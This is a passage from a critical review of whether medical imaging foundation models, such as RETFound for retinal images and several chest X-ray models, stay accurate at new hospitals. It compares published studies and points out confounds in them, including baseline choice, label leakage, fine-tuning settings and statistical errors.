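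The same study tested one kind of population shift more directly. Patients who have heart attacks tend to be older, so a network can seem to predict heart attacks when it is estimating age. Zhou and colleagues compared heart attack patients, whose mean age was 72.1, with four control groups whose mean ages ranged from 66.8 to 71.9. With the youngest controls, a simple model that used only age had an AUROC of 0.63, higher than either network pretrained on everyday photographs. RETFound's performance stayed stable as the age gap narrowed, which suggests that it relied less on age. This is encouraging, but the test covers only one shortcut and doesn't show how well RETFound performs on images from a new camera.

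The developers presented these results as a general advantage. *Foundation models in ophthalmology* (Chia, Antaki and colleagues, 2024), a review by several members of the RETFound team, lists better "zero-shot external performance" among RETFound's benefits. Other groups have since tested this claim. "Zero-shot" here means only that the network was not retrained at the new site, not that it classified images from written descriptions.

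### When the new hospital supplies labels

For the best-known REMEDIS result, the Google group fine-tuned each network further on labelled cases from the new site and measured how many it needed. Across the six tasks, REMEDIS matched the best baseline result with 1.4% to 33.2% of the labels. Chia and colleagues reported a 93% reduction in labels for macular oedema. On the NIH chest X-rays, REMEDIS reached the lower end of clinicians' performance with 1,179 labelled cases, compared with 2,630 for the JFT baseline and 11,959 for the ImageNet one.

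This property is data efficiency, the ability to improve quickly once a new hospital provides labels. It differs from robustness, which is good performance before the hospital has labelled anything. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* includes both in "data-efficient generalization", but most of REMEDIS's advantage in detecting macular oedema in Australia appeared only after retraining on local labels. REMEDIS was 1.3 points better than the JFT baseline before retraining, and 6.1 points better (0.816 against 0.755) after both networks had trained on all the Australian labels.

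The main RAD-DINO results are also about learning from local labels. In *Exploring Scalable Medical Image Encoders Beyond Text Supervision*, Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024) started from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model trained by self-distillation, and pretrained RAD-DINO on 838,336 chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Brazil. They tested it on VinDr-CXR from Vietnam, CANDID-PTX from New Zealand and RSNA-Pneumonia from the United States. They describe all three as external, although the RSNA images come from the NIH collection, which was part of the pretraining data.

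In each case, the developers fitted a linear probe to some of the dataset's labelled images and tested it on others. The classifier was therefore never tested on images from a new hospital, so the results don't measure how much performance it would lose at one.

The scores in the next table are areas under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect score is 100 and random guessing would score roughly the prevalence of the finding. CheXzero learned from pairs of X-rays and reports, and MRM learned by filling in hidden parts of both.

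| Dataset and finding | CheXzero | MRM | RAD-DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR, mean of seven findings | 40.0 | 51.3 | 52.8 |
| VinDr-CXR, pulmonary fibrosis | 33.1 | 47.1 | 59.4 |
| VinDr-CXR, tuberculosis | 33.5 | 59.3 | 66.3 |
| VinDr-CXR, enlarged heart | 74.4 | 79.7 | 69.9 |
| CANDID-PTX, pneumothorax | 57.5 | 74.9 | 80.1 |
| CANDID-PTX, chest tube | 42.9 | 58.2 | 90.8 |
| RSNA-Pneumonia, pneumonia | 68.9 | 71.4 | 71.0 |

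On VinDr-CXR, RAD-DINO's lead was largest for fibrosis and tuberculosis, each of which appears in fewer than 1% of the reports in MIMIC-CXR, the dataset used to train both CheXzero and MRM. Pérez-García and colleagues argue that a model trained on reports learns mainly what radiologists write about, whereas an image-only model can also learn features that radiologists leave out. The results for enlarged heart are consistent with this explanation, since reports describe the condition well and both report-trained models outperformed RAD-DINO on it.

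But RAD-DINO was also pretrained on more than twice as many images as either of them, from several hospitals and from outpatients as well as intensive care patients. When Pérez-García and colleagues pretrained it on about as many images as MRM, its mean score on VinDr-CXR was similar to MRM's. The amount and variety of the images therefore probably explain much of its lead over MRM. They explain less of its lead over the models trained to match images with reports, because RAD-DINO still outperformed those models when it was pretrained on MIMIC-CXR alone.

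The probing procedure was the same for every encoder, but image resolution, which matters for thin objects such as chest tubes, differed. RAD-DINO used images 518 pixels wide, MRM 448 and CheXzero 224. At 224 pixels, RAD-DINO's scores on CANDID-PTX fell but stayed above those of the models trained by image-text matching. The features that gave RAD-DINO its high score for chest tubes could also let a pneumothorax classifier use the tube as a shortcut.

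One RAD-DINO experiment did involve a new hospital system. Pérez-García and colleagues connected each frozen encoder to a language model, trained the language model on MIMIC-CXR to write reports, and tested the pair on X-rays from Indiana. They scored how well the findings in the generated reports matched those in the radiologists' reports, on a scale from 0 to 100. RAD-DINO fell 6.4 points, from 31.9 to 25.5, and CheXzero fell 8.1 points, from 26.2 to 18.1. The original DINOv2, which had no medical pretraining, fell only 6.3 points because it started lower, at 18.6.

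The version of RAD-DINO pretrained on MIMIC-CXR alone is a more informative comparison. It scored almost the same as the full version in Boston (31.5) but 1.7 points lower in Indiana (23.8). This is consistent with more varied pretraining data improving robustness. However, the confidence intervals for the two Indiana scores overlap widely, and the full version was pretrained on more images as well as on data from more hospitals.

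### Classification with no labels at all

CheXzero's developers claimed "expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images" in the title of their 2022 article. They pretrained the model on the X-rays in MIMIC-CXR and the 227,000 accompanying reports. CheXzero then uses zero-shot classification, which RAD-DINO can't do by itself because it has no text encoder.

The claim that CheXzero achieves expert-level detection is about its accuracy rather than its robustness. Because the model was trained without labelled data, it has no internal test set in the usual sense. The nearest equivalent would be held-out X-rays from the Boston hospital that supplied the reports, and only a comparison with those would show how much accuracy CheXzero loses elsewhere. A model can also match radiologists at one hospital and still be no more robust than a conventional supervised classifier,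 so later tests across many hospitals matter more for judging robustness.

### A lower internal score but a higher external one

RayDINO provides the strongest evidence of effective robustness in these studies. Moutakanni, Bojanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning*, pretrained it on 873,000 chest X-rays from the United States and Spain, using the DINOv2 method. They compared it with five other chest X-ray models, all trained on reports or diagnostic labels. They froze every encoder, trained small classifiers on CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR, and tested them on BRAX, a Brazilian dataset of about 41,000 images.

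With classifiers trained on CheXpert, RayDINO had an internal AUROC of 0.883, below the 0.894 of another model, UniChest. On data from Brazil, RayDINO scored 0.792, and the best competitor, ARK6, scored about 0.762. UniChest scored no higher than ARK6 there, so it lost at least 13 points, compared with 9 for RayDINO. Higher overall accuracy can't explain RayDINO's smaller drop, because UniChest was more accurate on the internal data.

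With classifiers trained on MIMIC-CXR, the difference was smaller. RayDINO fell from 0.817 to 0.790 and UniChest from 0.807 to about 0.769.

Moutakanni and colleagues also plotted external against internal scores and fitted a line, which is close to the standard test for effective robustness. RayDINO lay above the line, especially after training on CheXpert. The fit included RayDINO's results, which would tend to pull the line towards RayDINO and shrink the gap. But the line was fitted to only six encoders, so its slope is uncertain.

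A more serious problem is that UniChest and ARK6 had already learned from CheXpert's labels during pretraining. Shi and colleagues found with everyday photographs that this can make a model look less robust because it raises only the internal score. When Moutakanni and colleagues trained RayDINO's classifier on MIMIC-CXR labels and tested it on CheXpert, RayDINO scored 0.894, level with the best competitor. They accept that the original CheXpert comparison favours UniChest and ARK6, and interpret UniChest's larger drop in performance as overfitting to CheXpert.

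Every encoder had the same search over 156 classifier settings, but the architectures differed, and RayDINO was large, with 307 million parameters. The experiment suggests that self-supervised pretraining produces more robust models than pretraining on labels or reports. It doesn't test whether large-scale medical pretraining improves on the usual approach, because none of the competitors was a conventional network pretrained only on ImageNet.

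When Moutakanni and colleagues also removed the Spanish images from the pretraining data, internal AUROC fell by 0.4 points and external AUROC by 0.8. The larger external drop again fits the idea that variety helps robustness, but both drops are small, and the removal also left fewer images overall.

Another external test involved outlining organs and bones. The training images were artificial X-rays computed from CT scans, and the test images were real X-rays from Japan and Vietnam. RayDINO beat CheXzero by 11.1 points on the artificial images, 3.8 in Japan and 18.4 in Vietnam, measured by the overlap between the predicted and true outlines. Its lead shrank in Japan and grew in Vietnam, so these results show higher accuracy but no consistent reduction in the accuracy lost on external images.

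Moutakanni and colleagues trained classifiers on patients of one sex and tested them on the other, using the NIH and Stanford data. RayDINO scored higher than UniChest and ARK6 in every test, but it was no less sensitive to this shift. Its performance fell significantly in all four comparisons, while each of the other two models had at least one comparison without a significant loss.

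## Independent comparisons on retinal images

RETFound's weights are public, so other groups could fine-tune it and compare it with conventional networks of their choosing. When labelled images were plentiful, a good conventional network often did about as well, both on internal test data and at new sites. RETFound's advantage was clearest when labels were scarce, especially for detecting disease outside the eye.

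### Seven tasks and three conventional networks

Yew, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Are Traditional Deep Learning Model Approaches as Effective as a Retinal-Specific Foundation Model …?*, compared RETFound with three networks pretrained on labelled everyday photographs. ResNet50 is a standard convolutional network, ViT-base is a smaller version of RETFound's architecture, and SwinV2 is a more advanced transformer. ResNet50 was pretrained on 1.4 million ImageNet photographs and the other two on 14 million. Two of RETFound's developers co-authored the study, so it is only partly independent.

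| Task | Training and internal test | External test |
|---|---|---|
| Visual impairment from eye disease | SEED (Singapore) | Central India, Beijing, Hong Kong |
| Cataract | Malay participants in SEED | Chinese and Indian participants in SEED, Beijing |
| Diabetic retinopathy | APTOS-2019 (India) | IDRID (India), MESSIDOR-2 (France) |
| Glaucoma | SEED | ODIR-5K and GAMMA (China), PAPILA (Spain) |
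| Diabetes, hypertension, chronic kidney disease | SEED | SP2 (Singapore), Beijing, UK Biobank |

SEED, a population study of eye disease, has 53,090 images, and APTOS-2019 has 3,672. Yew and colleagues trained each network on all the training images, on 50% and 20% of them, and on sets of 400, 200 and 100 images, half of which showed disease. For retinopathy, which has five grades, the small sets had 500 and 250 images.

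When trained on all the labels, RETFound had an internal AUROC of 0.938 to 0.966 across the four eye diseases, compared with 0.914 to 0.965 for the other networks. Their external scores were also similar. Networks with similar internal and external scores have similar effective robustness, so RETFound's retinal pretraining gave it no clear advantage in AUROC or effective robustness when labels were plentiful.

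In the original study, by contrast, Zhou and colleagues reported a significant lead for RETFound on all three retinopathy datasets. The disagreement may be partly statistical, since the same small lead could be significant under one study's methods and "comparable" under the other's. Zhou and colleagues' confidence intervals covered only the variation between training runs and were so narrow (0.941 to 0.944 on APTOS-2019) that even a tiny lead could be significant. Yew and colleagues resampled the test data, which usually gives wider intervals, and required a P value below 0.017 because they made three comparisons.

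### When labels are scarce

With 500 or fewer training images, RETFound graded retinopathy significantly better than ResNet50 and ViT-base in both internal and external tests. Its performance did not differ significantly from SwinV2's (P ≥ 0.67).

With 400 or fewer images, RETFound's AUROC for glaucoma ranged from 0.738 to 0.990 across the internal and external test sets, compared with 0.613 to 0.868 for ResNet50 and 0.646 to 0.947 for SwinV2. RETFound was significantly better than ResNet50 in all but one comparison. Yew and colleagues describe SwinV2 as comparable to RETFound here too, but SwinV2's range is lower at both ends, and a real difference may not reach statistical significance on a small dataset. For visual impairment and cataract, all four networks performed similarly even with 100 training images.

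For systemic diseases, RETFound consistently outperformed the other networks when they were trained on few labelled images, but it had no distinct advantage when they were trained on all of them. With 100 training images each, RETFound's AUROC for hypertension was 0.705, compared with 0.648 for SwinV2 and 0.634 for ResNet50. For kidney disease it was 0.822, compared with 0.778 for SwinV2 and 0.743 for ViT-base. Yew and colleagues suggest that RETFound learned fine details of the retinal blood vessels by filling in hidden patches of images, and that networks pretrained on everyday photographs may not capture these details.

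The fine-tuning settings may have exaggerated these gaps. The three conventional networks trained for 40 passes through the data at a fixed learning rate of 0.00001, which keeps each update very small. With 100 images in batches of 16, they received only about 280 updates, perhaps too few to train a new output layer. RETFound trained for 50 passes with a base learning rate of 0.005. If Yew and colleagues scaled that rate by batch size, as RETFound's public code does, the peak rate in its final layers was about 0.0003, or 30 times the conventional networks' rate. The conventional networks' settings may partly explain ResNet50's poor results, although SwinV2 did well on eye diseases with the same settings.

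### Hypertension in Singapore and in Britain

When trained with few labels, RETFound led in both internal and external tests, so its lead could reflect higher accuracy everywhere rather than greater robustness to distribution shift. A rough check is possible for hypertension, because Yew and colleagues report the range of external scores for networks trained on 400 or fewer images.

| External cohort | RETFound | ResNet50, ViT-base and SwinV2 |
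|---|---|---|
| SP2, Singapore | 0.730–0.740 | 0.653–0.720 |
| UK Biobank | 0.599–0.622 | 0.557–0.612 |

SP2 is a separate study from SEED but covers the same country and the same three main ethnic groups, so it can stand in for an internal test set. At the midpoints of these ranges, RETFound led by about 5 points in Singapore and by less than 3 in UK Biobank.

A lead would normally shrink when every network does worse. A network that guesses would score 0.5 in either cohort, so suppose the baseline trend passes through that point. On the logit scale, a line through it and the conventional networks' midpoints predicts that RETFound's 0.735 in Singapore would fall to 0.609 in UK Biobank. The midpoint of its actual scores there was 0.611. The calculation is crude, because midpoints aren't the scores of real networks, but it shows no sign of effective robustness.

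RETFound also lost significant accuracy on data from Beijing and UK Biobank, although Yew and colleagues had expected it to lose less. They attribute such losses mainly to ethnic differences, noting that RETFound's retinopathy score fell further in France than in India and its glaucoma score fell further in Spain than in China.

Ethnicity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. SEED includes many Chinese participants, yet the systemic-disease scores fell in Beijing as well. Age may also matter. SP2 includes people in their twenties, whereas UK Biobank participants were 40 to 76. Because hypertension becomes more common with age, a network that can estimate age from the retina can predict hypertension more easily in SP2.

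RETFound's developers nevertheless plan to pretrain on more varied images. The National University of Singapore, in announcing a successor, describes current models' training data as geographically and demographically narrow and promises images from every continent except Antarctica (NUS, 2025). Members of the RETFound team have already pretrained parallel RETFound models on images from two countries, which tests the effect of the source more directly.

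### Community screening in Shanghai

The most favourable independent result for RETFound comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *RETFound-enhanced community-based fundus disease screening*. They pooled 5,090 images from MESSIDOR-2, APTOS-2019 and IDRID, trained three networks on 80% of them to detect diabetic retinopathy, and kept the other 20% for internal testing. The external test set, from community screening in Shanghai, had 337 images with retinopathy and 1,115 normal ones. These images were of lower quality than clinic photographs because staff often took them without darkening the room or dilating the pupils.

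ResNet50 and EfficientNetB3, another convolutional network, started from ImageNet weights. Youden's index in the table is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

| Network | Sensitivity, internal → external | Specificity, internal → external | Youden's index, internal → external |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETFound | 96.22% → 82.79% | 83.17% → 78.48% | 0.794 → 0.613 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 90.64% → 67.95% | 87.62% → 82.60% | 0.783 → 0.506 |
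| ResNet50 | 92.83% → 61.72% | 85.88% → 91.56% | 0.787 → 0.533 |

RETFound's sensitivity fell by 13 points, compared with 23 for EfficientNetB3 and 31 for ResNet50. The three networks had almost the same internal Youden's index, so higher internal accuracy can't easily explain RETFound's smaller drop.

But ResNet50's specificity rose by nearly 6 points in Shanghai. It gave lower scores to diseased and healthy eyes alike, so part of its lost sensitivity reflects a threshold that no longer fitted. If the scores for healthy and diseased eyes follow normal distributions with equal spread, sensitivity and specificity at one threshold are enough to estimate AUROC:

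AUROC = Φ( [Φ⁻¹(sensitivity) + Φ⁻¹(specificity)] / √2 ).

This estimate gives 0.96 to 0.97 for the internal test, close to the 0.956 to 0.976 that Zhang and colleagues report. For Shanghai, it gives 0.89 for RETFound, 0.88 for ResNet50 and 0.84 for EfficientNetB3. By this estimate, ResNet50 still ranked the Shanghai images almost as well as RETFound and mainly needed a new threshold. However, Zhang and colleagues report that RETFound had the smallest decrease, so the estimate may overstate ResNet50's performance. RETFound's advantage over EfficientNetB3 seems more certain, since EfficientNetB3 had lower external sensitivity and only slightly higher specificity.

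Fine-tuning on labeled local images helped more than the choice of network. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned RETFound on 6,599 Shanghai images of retinopathy and two other eye diseases. On the same retinopathy and normal test images, the fine-tuned model had a sensitivity of 95.25% and a specificity of 92.47%. The better of two commercial products scored 78.93% and 77.67%, not far below RETFound's scores without local training. Most of RETFound's reported advantage over commercial software therefore probably came from training on Shanghai images.

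In *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026) trained networks on 3,059 photographs from Bangladesh to recognise nine conditions. A threshold fixed in advance also failed here on REFUGE, an external dataset from a different camera. With that threshold, the averaged output of three ImageNet-pretrained convolutional networks classified only 24% of eyes without glaucoma as glaucoma-free.

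RETFound, fine-tuned on the same photographs, did worse than the three networks combined on REFUGE and two other external datasets, although its AUROC on REFUGE was similar. The three networks had an advantage, because they were combined against a single model and two of them used larger images. The comparison still shows that RETFound doesn't reliably beat convolutional networks at new sites.

A change of scanner doesn't always lower the performance of either kind of network. Du, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Detection of Disease Features on Retinal OCT Scans Using RETFound*, trained RETFound and ResNet-50 on 1,770 OCT scans from a Zeiss machine in Pittsburgh. On 968 scans from Heidelberg machines, both networks had an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99 for separating diseased scans from healthy ones and for detecting drusen, which are deposits under the retina. On the internal test scans, RETFound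 averaged only 0.80 over five features and ResNet-50 averaged 0.78. The external set was evidently easier, and both networks scored too close to the maximum on it to show which is more robust.

### Larger general-purpose encoders

ImageNet networks are no longer the strongest alternative to retinal pretraining. *Generalist versus Specialist Vision Foundation Models for Ocular Disease and Oculomics* (Zhou, Nderitu and colleagues, 2025), led by RETFound's own developers, compared RETFound with DINOv2, pretrained on 142 million general images, and DINOv3, pretrained on 1.7 billion. It included the original masked-autoencoder version of RETFound and a newer one that started from DINOv2 and continued training on 904,000 retinal images. Six of the ten tasks were in eye disease. The other four, repeated from the original RETFound study, were predicting heart attack, stroke, heart failure and Parkinson's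 disease, again with an external test in UK Biobank.

| Model | Average internal AUROC, ten tasks | Average AUROC in UK Biobank, four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 0.800 | 0.560 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.816 | 0.549 |
| RETFound, masked autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.571 |
| RETFound, DINOv2 | 0.830 | 0.599 |

On the internal data, DINOv3 did slightly better than the original RETFound, despite having no retinal pretraining. In UK Biobank, both versions of RETFound did better than both general models. This may reflect robustness, but the internal averages include eye diseases and the UK Biobank averages don't, so the two columns don't show how much each model's performance dropped. All four models were fairly close to chance in UK Biobank.

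On the external retinopathy tests, AUROC was similar for all four models. The newer RETFound had the highest F1 score, at 0.402, compared with 0.381 for DINOv3. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct. It depends on the final grade the model assigns, so a model can improve its F1 without ranking patients any better.

The confidence intervals in this study are about 14 times too narrow. Zhou and colleagues resampled each test set 200 times, then divided the standard deviation of the resulting scores by √200 to obtain a standard error, but that standard deviation already estimates the standard error. The finding that the newer RETFound significantly outperformed DINOv3 doesn't depend on these intervals, because it comes from a test on the paired scores across the ten tasks.

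Comparing the newer RETFound with the large DINOv2 model it started from gives a more direct estimate of the benefit of retinal pretraining. After fine-tuning, the newer RETFound had an internal average of 0.830, and DINOv2 had 0.731. But DINOv2 did better as a frozen encoder with a linear probe (0.746), which suggests that the shared fine-tuning settings suited it badly. With linear probes, the newer RETFound scored 0.787, so its lead was 4 points instead of 10.

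*FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found that frozen features from general image encoders outperformed those from retinal encoders. Across ten public datasets, linear probes on general encoders, including DINOv2 and DINOv3, had a mean AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.667 for probes on the retinal encoders (VisionFM and versions of RETFound). The general encoders led by 15 to 18 points in detecting any retinopathy, referable retinopathy and glaucoma.

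Restrepo and colleagues highlight a 16.2-point gap on mBRSET, a Brazilian dataset of smartphone photographs, as a sign that retinal pretraining may be weak on unfamiliar cameras. But the gap between the overall means was 16.1 points, so the smartphone result isn't unusual. They also evaluated each dataset separately, so the probe results, like RAD-DINO's, don't show how much accuracy a classifier loses at a new hospital.

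A 16-point deficit is hard to reconcile with the results from RETFound's developers, who found the original RETFound less than 2 points behind DINOv3 with linear probes. One possible cause of the discrepancy is how the features were scaled before fitting the probe. Zhou and colleagues found that the original RETFound's features for different UK Biobank images had an average cosine similarity of 0.975, where 1 means two sets of features point in the same direction. A linear classifier then has to pick out small differences, so its settings may matter more than usual.

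### Baselines, label counts and tasks

The size of RETFound's advantage depends heavily on the model it is compared with. In *Does Data-Efficient Generalization Exacerbate Bias in Foundation Models?*, Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues (2024) compared it with the same architecture trained from random weights, using images from Brazilian patients. They selected 1,416 images, half with diabetic retinopathy, and used 60% of them for training. RETFound's pretraining data included no South American images, but both networks were trained on labelled Brazilian images, so this study also tests adaptation.

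| Share of training labels | RETFound AUROC | AUROC from random weights | RETFound's gap between age groups | RETFound's gap between sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.917 | 0.653 | 7.5 points | 4.1 points |
| 75% | 0.865 | 0.631 | 16.4 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.813 | 0.628 | 13.9 | 0.2 |
| 25% | 0.689 | 0.607 | 24.0 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.536 | 0.567 | 8.8 | 2.4 |

RETFound led by 26 points with all the labels mostly because about 850 images are too few to train such a large network from random weights. A hospital would normally start from ImageNet weights instead, and Yew and colleagues found much smaller differences between RETFound and networks of that kind.

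When trained on all the labels, RETFound also had smaller gaps between patient groups than the other network, whose AUROC differed by 22.3 points between age groups and 11.8 between the sexes. Queiroz and colleagues conclude that RETFound's age bias grows when labels are scarce, but the trend is uneven and the test set had only about 425 images. More than half of the selected images came from patients aged 51 to 75, which leaves roughly 180 test images for the other three age groups combined. Random variation could produce large gaps in groups that small. The small gap at 10% of the labels isn't reassuring, because RETFound was barely better than guessing with that few labels.

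RETFound's failure with about 85 Brazilian images also limits the claim that it needs few labels. In Singapore it matched or beat the conventional networks with 100 images, but the fine-tuning settings and tasks were different. A stronger general model can remove this advantage. When Zhou and colleagues used 10% of the training data, DINOv3 averaged 0.728 across the ten tasks, compared with 0.720 for the newer RETFound.

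Even when labels are plentiful, the benefit of retinal pretraining depends on the task. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) compared 12 or 13 models on each of four retinal tasks. RETFound, with 303 million parameters, was worth its size only for five-stage retinopathy grading, where accuracy reached 71.15%. Smaller ImageNet-pretrained networks reached 99.24% on macular oedema and 97.96% on OCT classification, which left little room for retinal pretraining to help. The developers' claim is therefore best supported on difficult tasks, such as detecting systemic disease from the retina, but RETFound's own accuracy on those tasks is low in UK Biobank.

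## Chest X-ray models tested across hospitals

Most of the retinal comparisons tested one foundation model on a few external datasets, but chest X-ray models have been tested more broadly. *Benchmarking Chest X-ray Diagnosis Models Across Multinational Datasets* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test so far. Its 2026 revision covers ten models and 466,135 X-rays from 12 datasets in six countries. Two vision-language models did best, followed by ordinary supervised networks, which came ahead of better-known vision-language models such as CheXzero. Most of the models did worse on hospital data that none of them had seen.

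### Ten models, twelve datasets

Seven of the datasets are public. The other five contain 385,559 X-rays from hospital archives: one in Nagoya, one at Jinling Hospital in Nanjing, one pooled from several Nanjing hospitals, and two in Germany. All five were private when developers built the ten models. One of the German datasets, TAIX-Ray, contains bedside X-rays from Aachen and became public in 2026. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) also treats TAIX-Ray as unseen, but only because no model's documentation lists it.

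Xu and colleagues ran nine of the models as their developers had released them and built the tenth themselves from CheXagent's image encoder.

| Model | What it learned from |
|---|---|
| CheXzero | Matching X-rays to their reports |
| BioViL-T | Matching X-rays to their reports, using each patient's earlier images |
| MedKLIP | Findings extracted from reports, with a written description of each |
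| MAVL | As MedKLIP, with each disease described by visual aspects such as shape and texture |
| PsPG | CLIP, adapted to labelled chest X-rays with machine-generated prompts |
| DenseNet, ResNet | Diagnostic labels from several public collections |
| X-Raydar | Diagnostic labels from six British hospitals |
| CheXagent | About 6 million questions and answers on X-rays |
| CheXagent-AutoGluon | CheXagent's frozen image encoder, plus classifiers trained on Stanford labels |

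Although MedKLIP and MAVL are called foundation models, their training includes something close to the diagnostic labels used to train the supervised networks. Software first reduces each report to a list of findings marked present or absent, and the model learns to predict those marks from the image. CheXzero's training doesn't include such labels.

### Specificity at 95% sensitivity

The benchmark's main measure is specificity at 95% sensitivity. For each finding, Xu and colleagues set the threshold at which the model detects 95% of the patients who have it, then measure the share of patients without it whom the model correctly clears. This measure suits a hospital that wants a model to rule out disease.

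Suppose 1,000 patients have a chest X-ray and 100 of them have fluid around the lungs. At 95% sensitivity, the model flags 95 of these patients and misses 5. If its specificity is 37%, it clears 333 of the 900 patients without fluid and flags the other 567. Radiologists would have to read 662 flagged X-rays, of which only 14% show fluid. They would not need to read the other 338, including the 5 that show fluid but were missed.

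A model that guesses would have a specificity of 0.05, because it would have to flag a random 95% of all patients to catch 95% of the sick ones. If scores for patients with and without the finding follow normal distributions with equal spread, the measure also has a simple relation to AUROC:

specificity at 95% sensitivity = Φ( √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 1.645 ).

By this formula, an AUROC of 0.82 gives a specificity of only 0.36, and even an AUROC of 0.95 gives 0.75. A model whose AUROC looks respectable in a research article can therefore still leave radiologists with most of their work.

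Xu and colleagues set the threshold for each dataset using that dataset's labels, so the measure reflects how well a model ranks patients but not whether a threshold chosen at one hospital would work at another.

### Which models did best

MAVL and MedKLIP both had an average specificity of 0.37, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.30 to 0.44. On average, only 18% to 19% of the patients they flagged had the finding. DenseNet and ResNet followed, then CheXagent-AutoGluon. CheXzero, BioViL-T, PsPG and X-Raydar scored lower. MAVL and MedKLIP still led when Xu and colleagues compared the models only on findings that all of them could score.

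CheXzero, BioViL-T, MedKLIP and MAVL were all pretrained on the same Boston collection, MIMIC-CXR, so the amount of pretraining data can't explain this order. The top two differ from the others in using extracted findings and detailed disease descriptions. This could plausibly explain their lead, but the models also differ in architecture and image size, and the benchmark didn't vary these one at a time.

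Another group found much the same order. *KEPIL* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports zero-shot results for these four models and the group's own new model. The table gives AUROCs, and its last column covers findings that never appear in the MIMIC-CXR pretraining data.

| Model | Stanford | NIH | Spain, familiar findings | Spain, unfamiliar findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAVL | 0.901 | 0.736 | 0.788 | 0.704 |
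| MedKLIP | 0.880 | 0.723 | 0.779 | 0.603 |
| CheXzero | 0.879 | 0.670 | 0.732 | 0.667 |
| BioViL-T | 0.709 | 0.604 | 0.658 | 0.589 |

MedKLIP outperformed CheXzero on familiar findings in Spain but did worse on unfamiliar ones. Learning from extracted findings may therefore help mainly with those findings. Luo and colleagues didn't include a supervised network, so their results can't show whether any of these models is more robust than a conventional one.

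X-Raydar's specificity was between 0.05 and 0.07 for small, medium and large findings, which is about what guessing would achieve. In the benchmark's first version, its AUROC on the Chinese data was 0.36, so it usually ranked a healthy patient above a sick one. A network trained on labels from six hospitals is unlikely to be that bad, so a fault in preparing the images or in matching its outputs to the benchmark's labels seems more likely. To score pneumonia, for example, Xu and colleagues took the highest of X-Raydar's scores for five findings, including bronchial changes. X-Raydar's low rank is therefore poor evidence against supervised training.

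CheXagent itself is not ranked because it outputs only "yes" or "no", with no score on which to set a threshold. CheXagent-AutoGluon is closer to how a hospital might use a pretrained encoder, since its classifiers were trained on 225,008 labelled X-rays from Stanford alone. But the benchmark includes no conventional network trained on the same Stanford labels. DenseNet and ResNet were trained on labels from several hospitals, which may be why they did better.

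### Countries and types of finding

MAVL, MedKLIP and DenseNet were the top three models in four of the six countries. In Spain, ResNet had the highest specificity, at 0.48, but it had trained on X-rays from the same Spanish collection. MAVL came fourth there, with 0.40. In Germany, DenseNet came fourth.

The type of finding mattered more than the choice among the leading models. Before calculating any results, Xu and colleagues sorted findings by how much of the image they usually occupy. Focal findings, such as nodules and fractures, are small. Regional ones, such as pneumonia, fill part of a lung, and diffuse ones, such as oedema, affect much of the image. Averaged over nine models, specificity was 0.15 for focal findings, 0.23 for regional and 0.34 for diffuse. Even the three best models had a specificity of only about 0.21 on focal findings, compared with 0.45–0.47 on diffuse ones.

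A hospital's results depend heavily on which findings it uses the model to detect. They also depend on which findings are labeled in the dataset, which complicates comparisons between hospitals.

### From public data to hospital archives

MAVL, DenseNet and MedKLIP had specificities between 0.42 and 0.43 on the public datasets. All three did worse on the five hospital archives.

| Model | Public datasets | Loss | Hospital archives |
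|---|---|---|---|
| MedKLIP | 0.42–0.43 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| MAVL | 0.42–0.43 | 0.13 | about 0.30 |
| DenseNet | 0.42–0.43 | 0.15 | about 0.28 |

In the earlier example, these losses mean that MedKLIP would clear 81 fewer of the 900 patients without fluid, MAVL 117 fewer and DenseNet 135 fewer.

The three models scored about the same on public data, so higher accuracy there can't explain why MedKLIP's performance dropped less at the hospitals. With DenseNet as the baseline, MedKLIP did about 5 points better at the hospitals than expected from its public score, and MAVL about 2 points better, which looks like effective robustness.

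DenseNet, however, had trained on images from most of the public collections in the benchmark, while MedKLIP had trained only on MIMIC-CXR. The public score therefore largely measures internal performance for DenseNet and external performance for MedKLIP. This can make DenseNet look less robust than it is, a problem also seen in Shi and colleagues' study of photographs.

The two supervised networks, ResNet and DenseNet, learned from the same labelled collections, but ResNet took larger images, 512 pixels wide instead of 224. ResNet scored lower than DenseNet on the public data and higher on the hospital archives. A line through these two baselines would slope downwards, predicting that models that do better on public data do worse in hospitals. That prediction is not credible, but drawing a better line would require more baselines.

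MAVL and MedKLIP are even more alike. They use the same type of image encoder, the same pretraining images and the same general method, and they covered the same 24 public findings in the first version of the benchmark. Yet MAVL lost 4 points more than MedKLIP and only 2 points less than the supervised DenseNet. If pretraining on reports explained MedKLIP's smaller loss, MAVL's loss should have been about as small.

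Statistical noise could account for much of this. The margin of error on each leading model's overall average is about 7 points, larger than MedKLIP's 5-point advantage over DenseNet. These margins mostly reflect differences between findings, so comparing the two models on each finding could be more precise. Xu and colleagues have published every model's scores on each dataset and finding, so other researchers could make that comparison without access to the X-rays.

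A few patients can also determine the specificity measured at 95% sensitivity. The threshold must be low enough to catch 95% of the X-rays that show a given finding, and in one public dataset only three X-rays showed a lung lesion. A single unusual case can therefore determine the specificity for that finding, and the average weights all findings equally, regardless of their number of cases.

### Different findings and sicker patients

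The datasets don't all label the same findings. For example, only Jinling Hospital recorded bone destruction and air under the skin, and only the Spanish dataset includes a flattened diaphragm. The models also differ in what they can detect. DenseNet has outputs for 18 findings and MAVL for 24, while CheXzero accepts any finding described in words. A model with a short list isn't tested on some of the hardest findings, so part of the difference between public and hospital averages may come from differences in which findings were tested.

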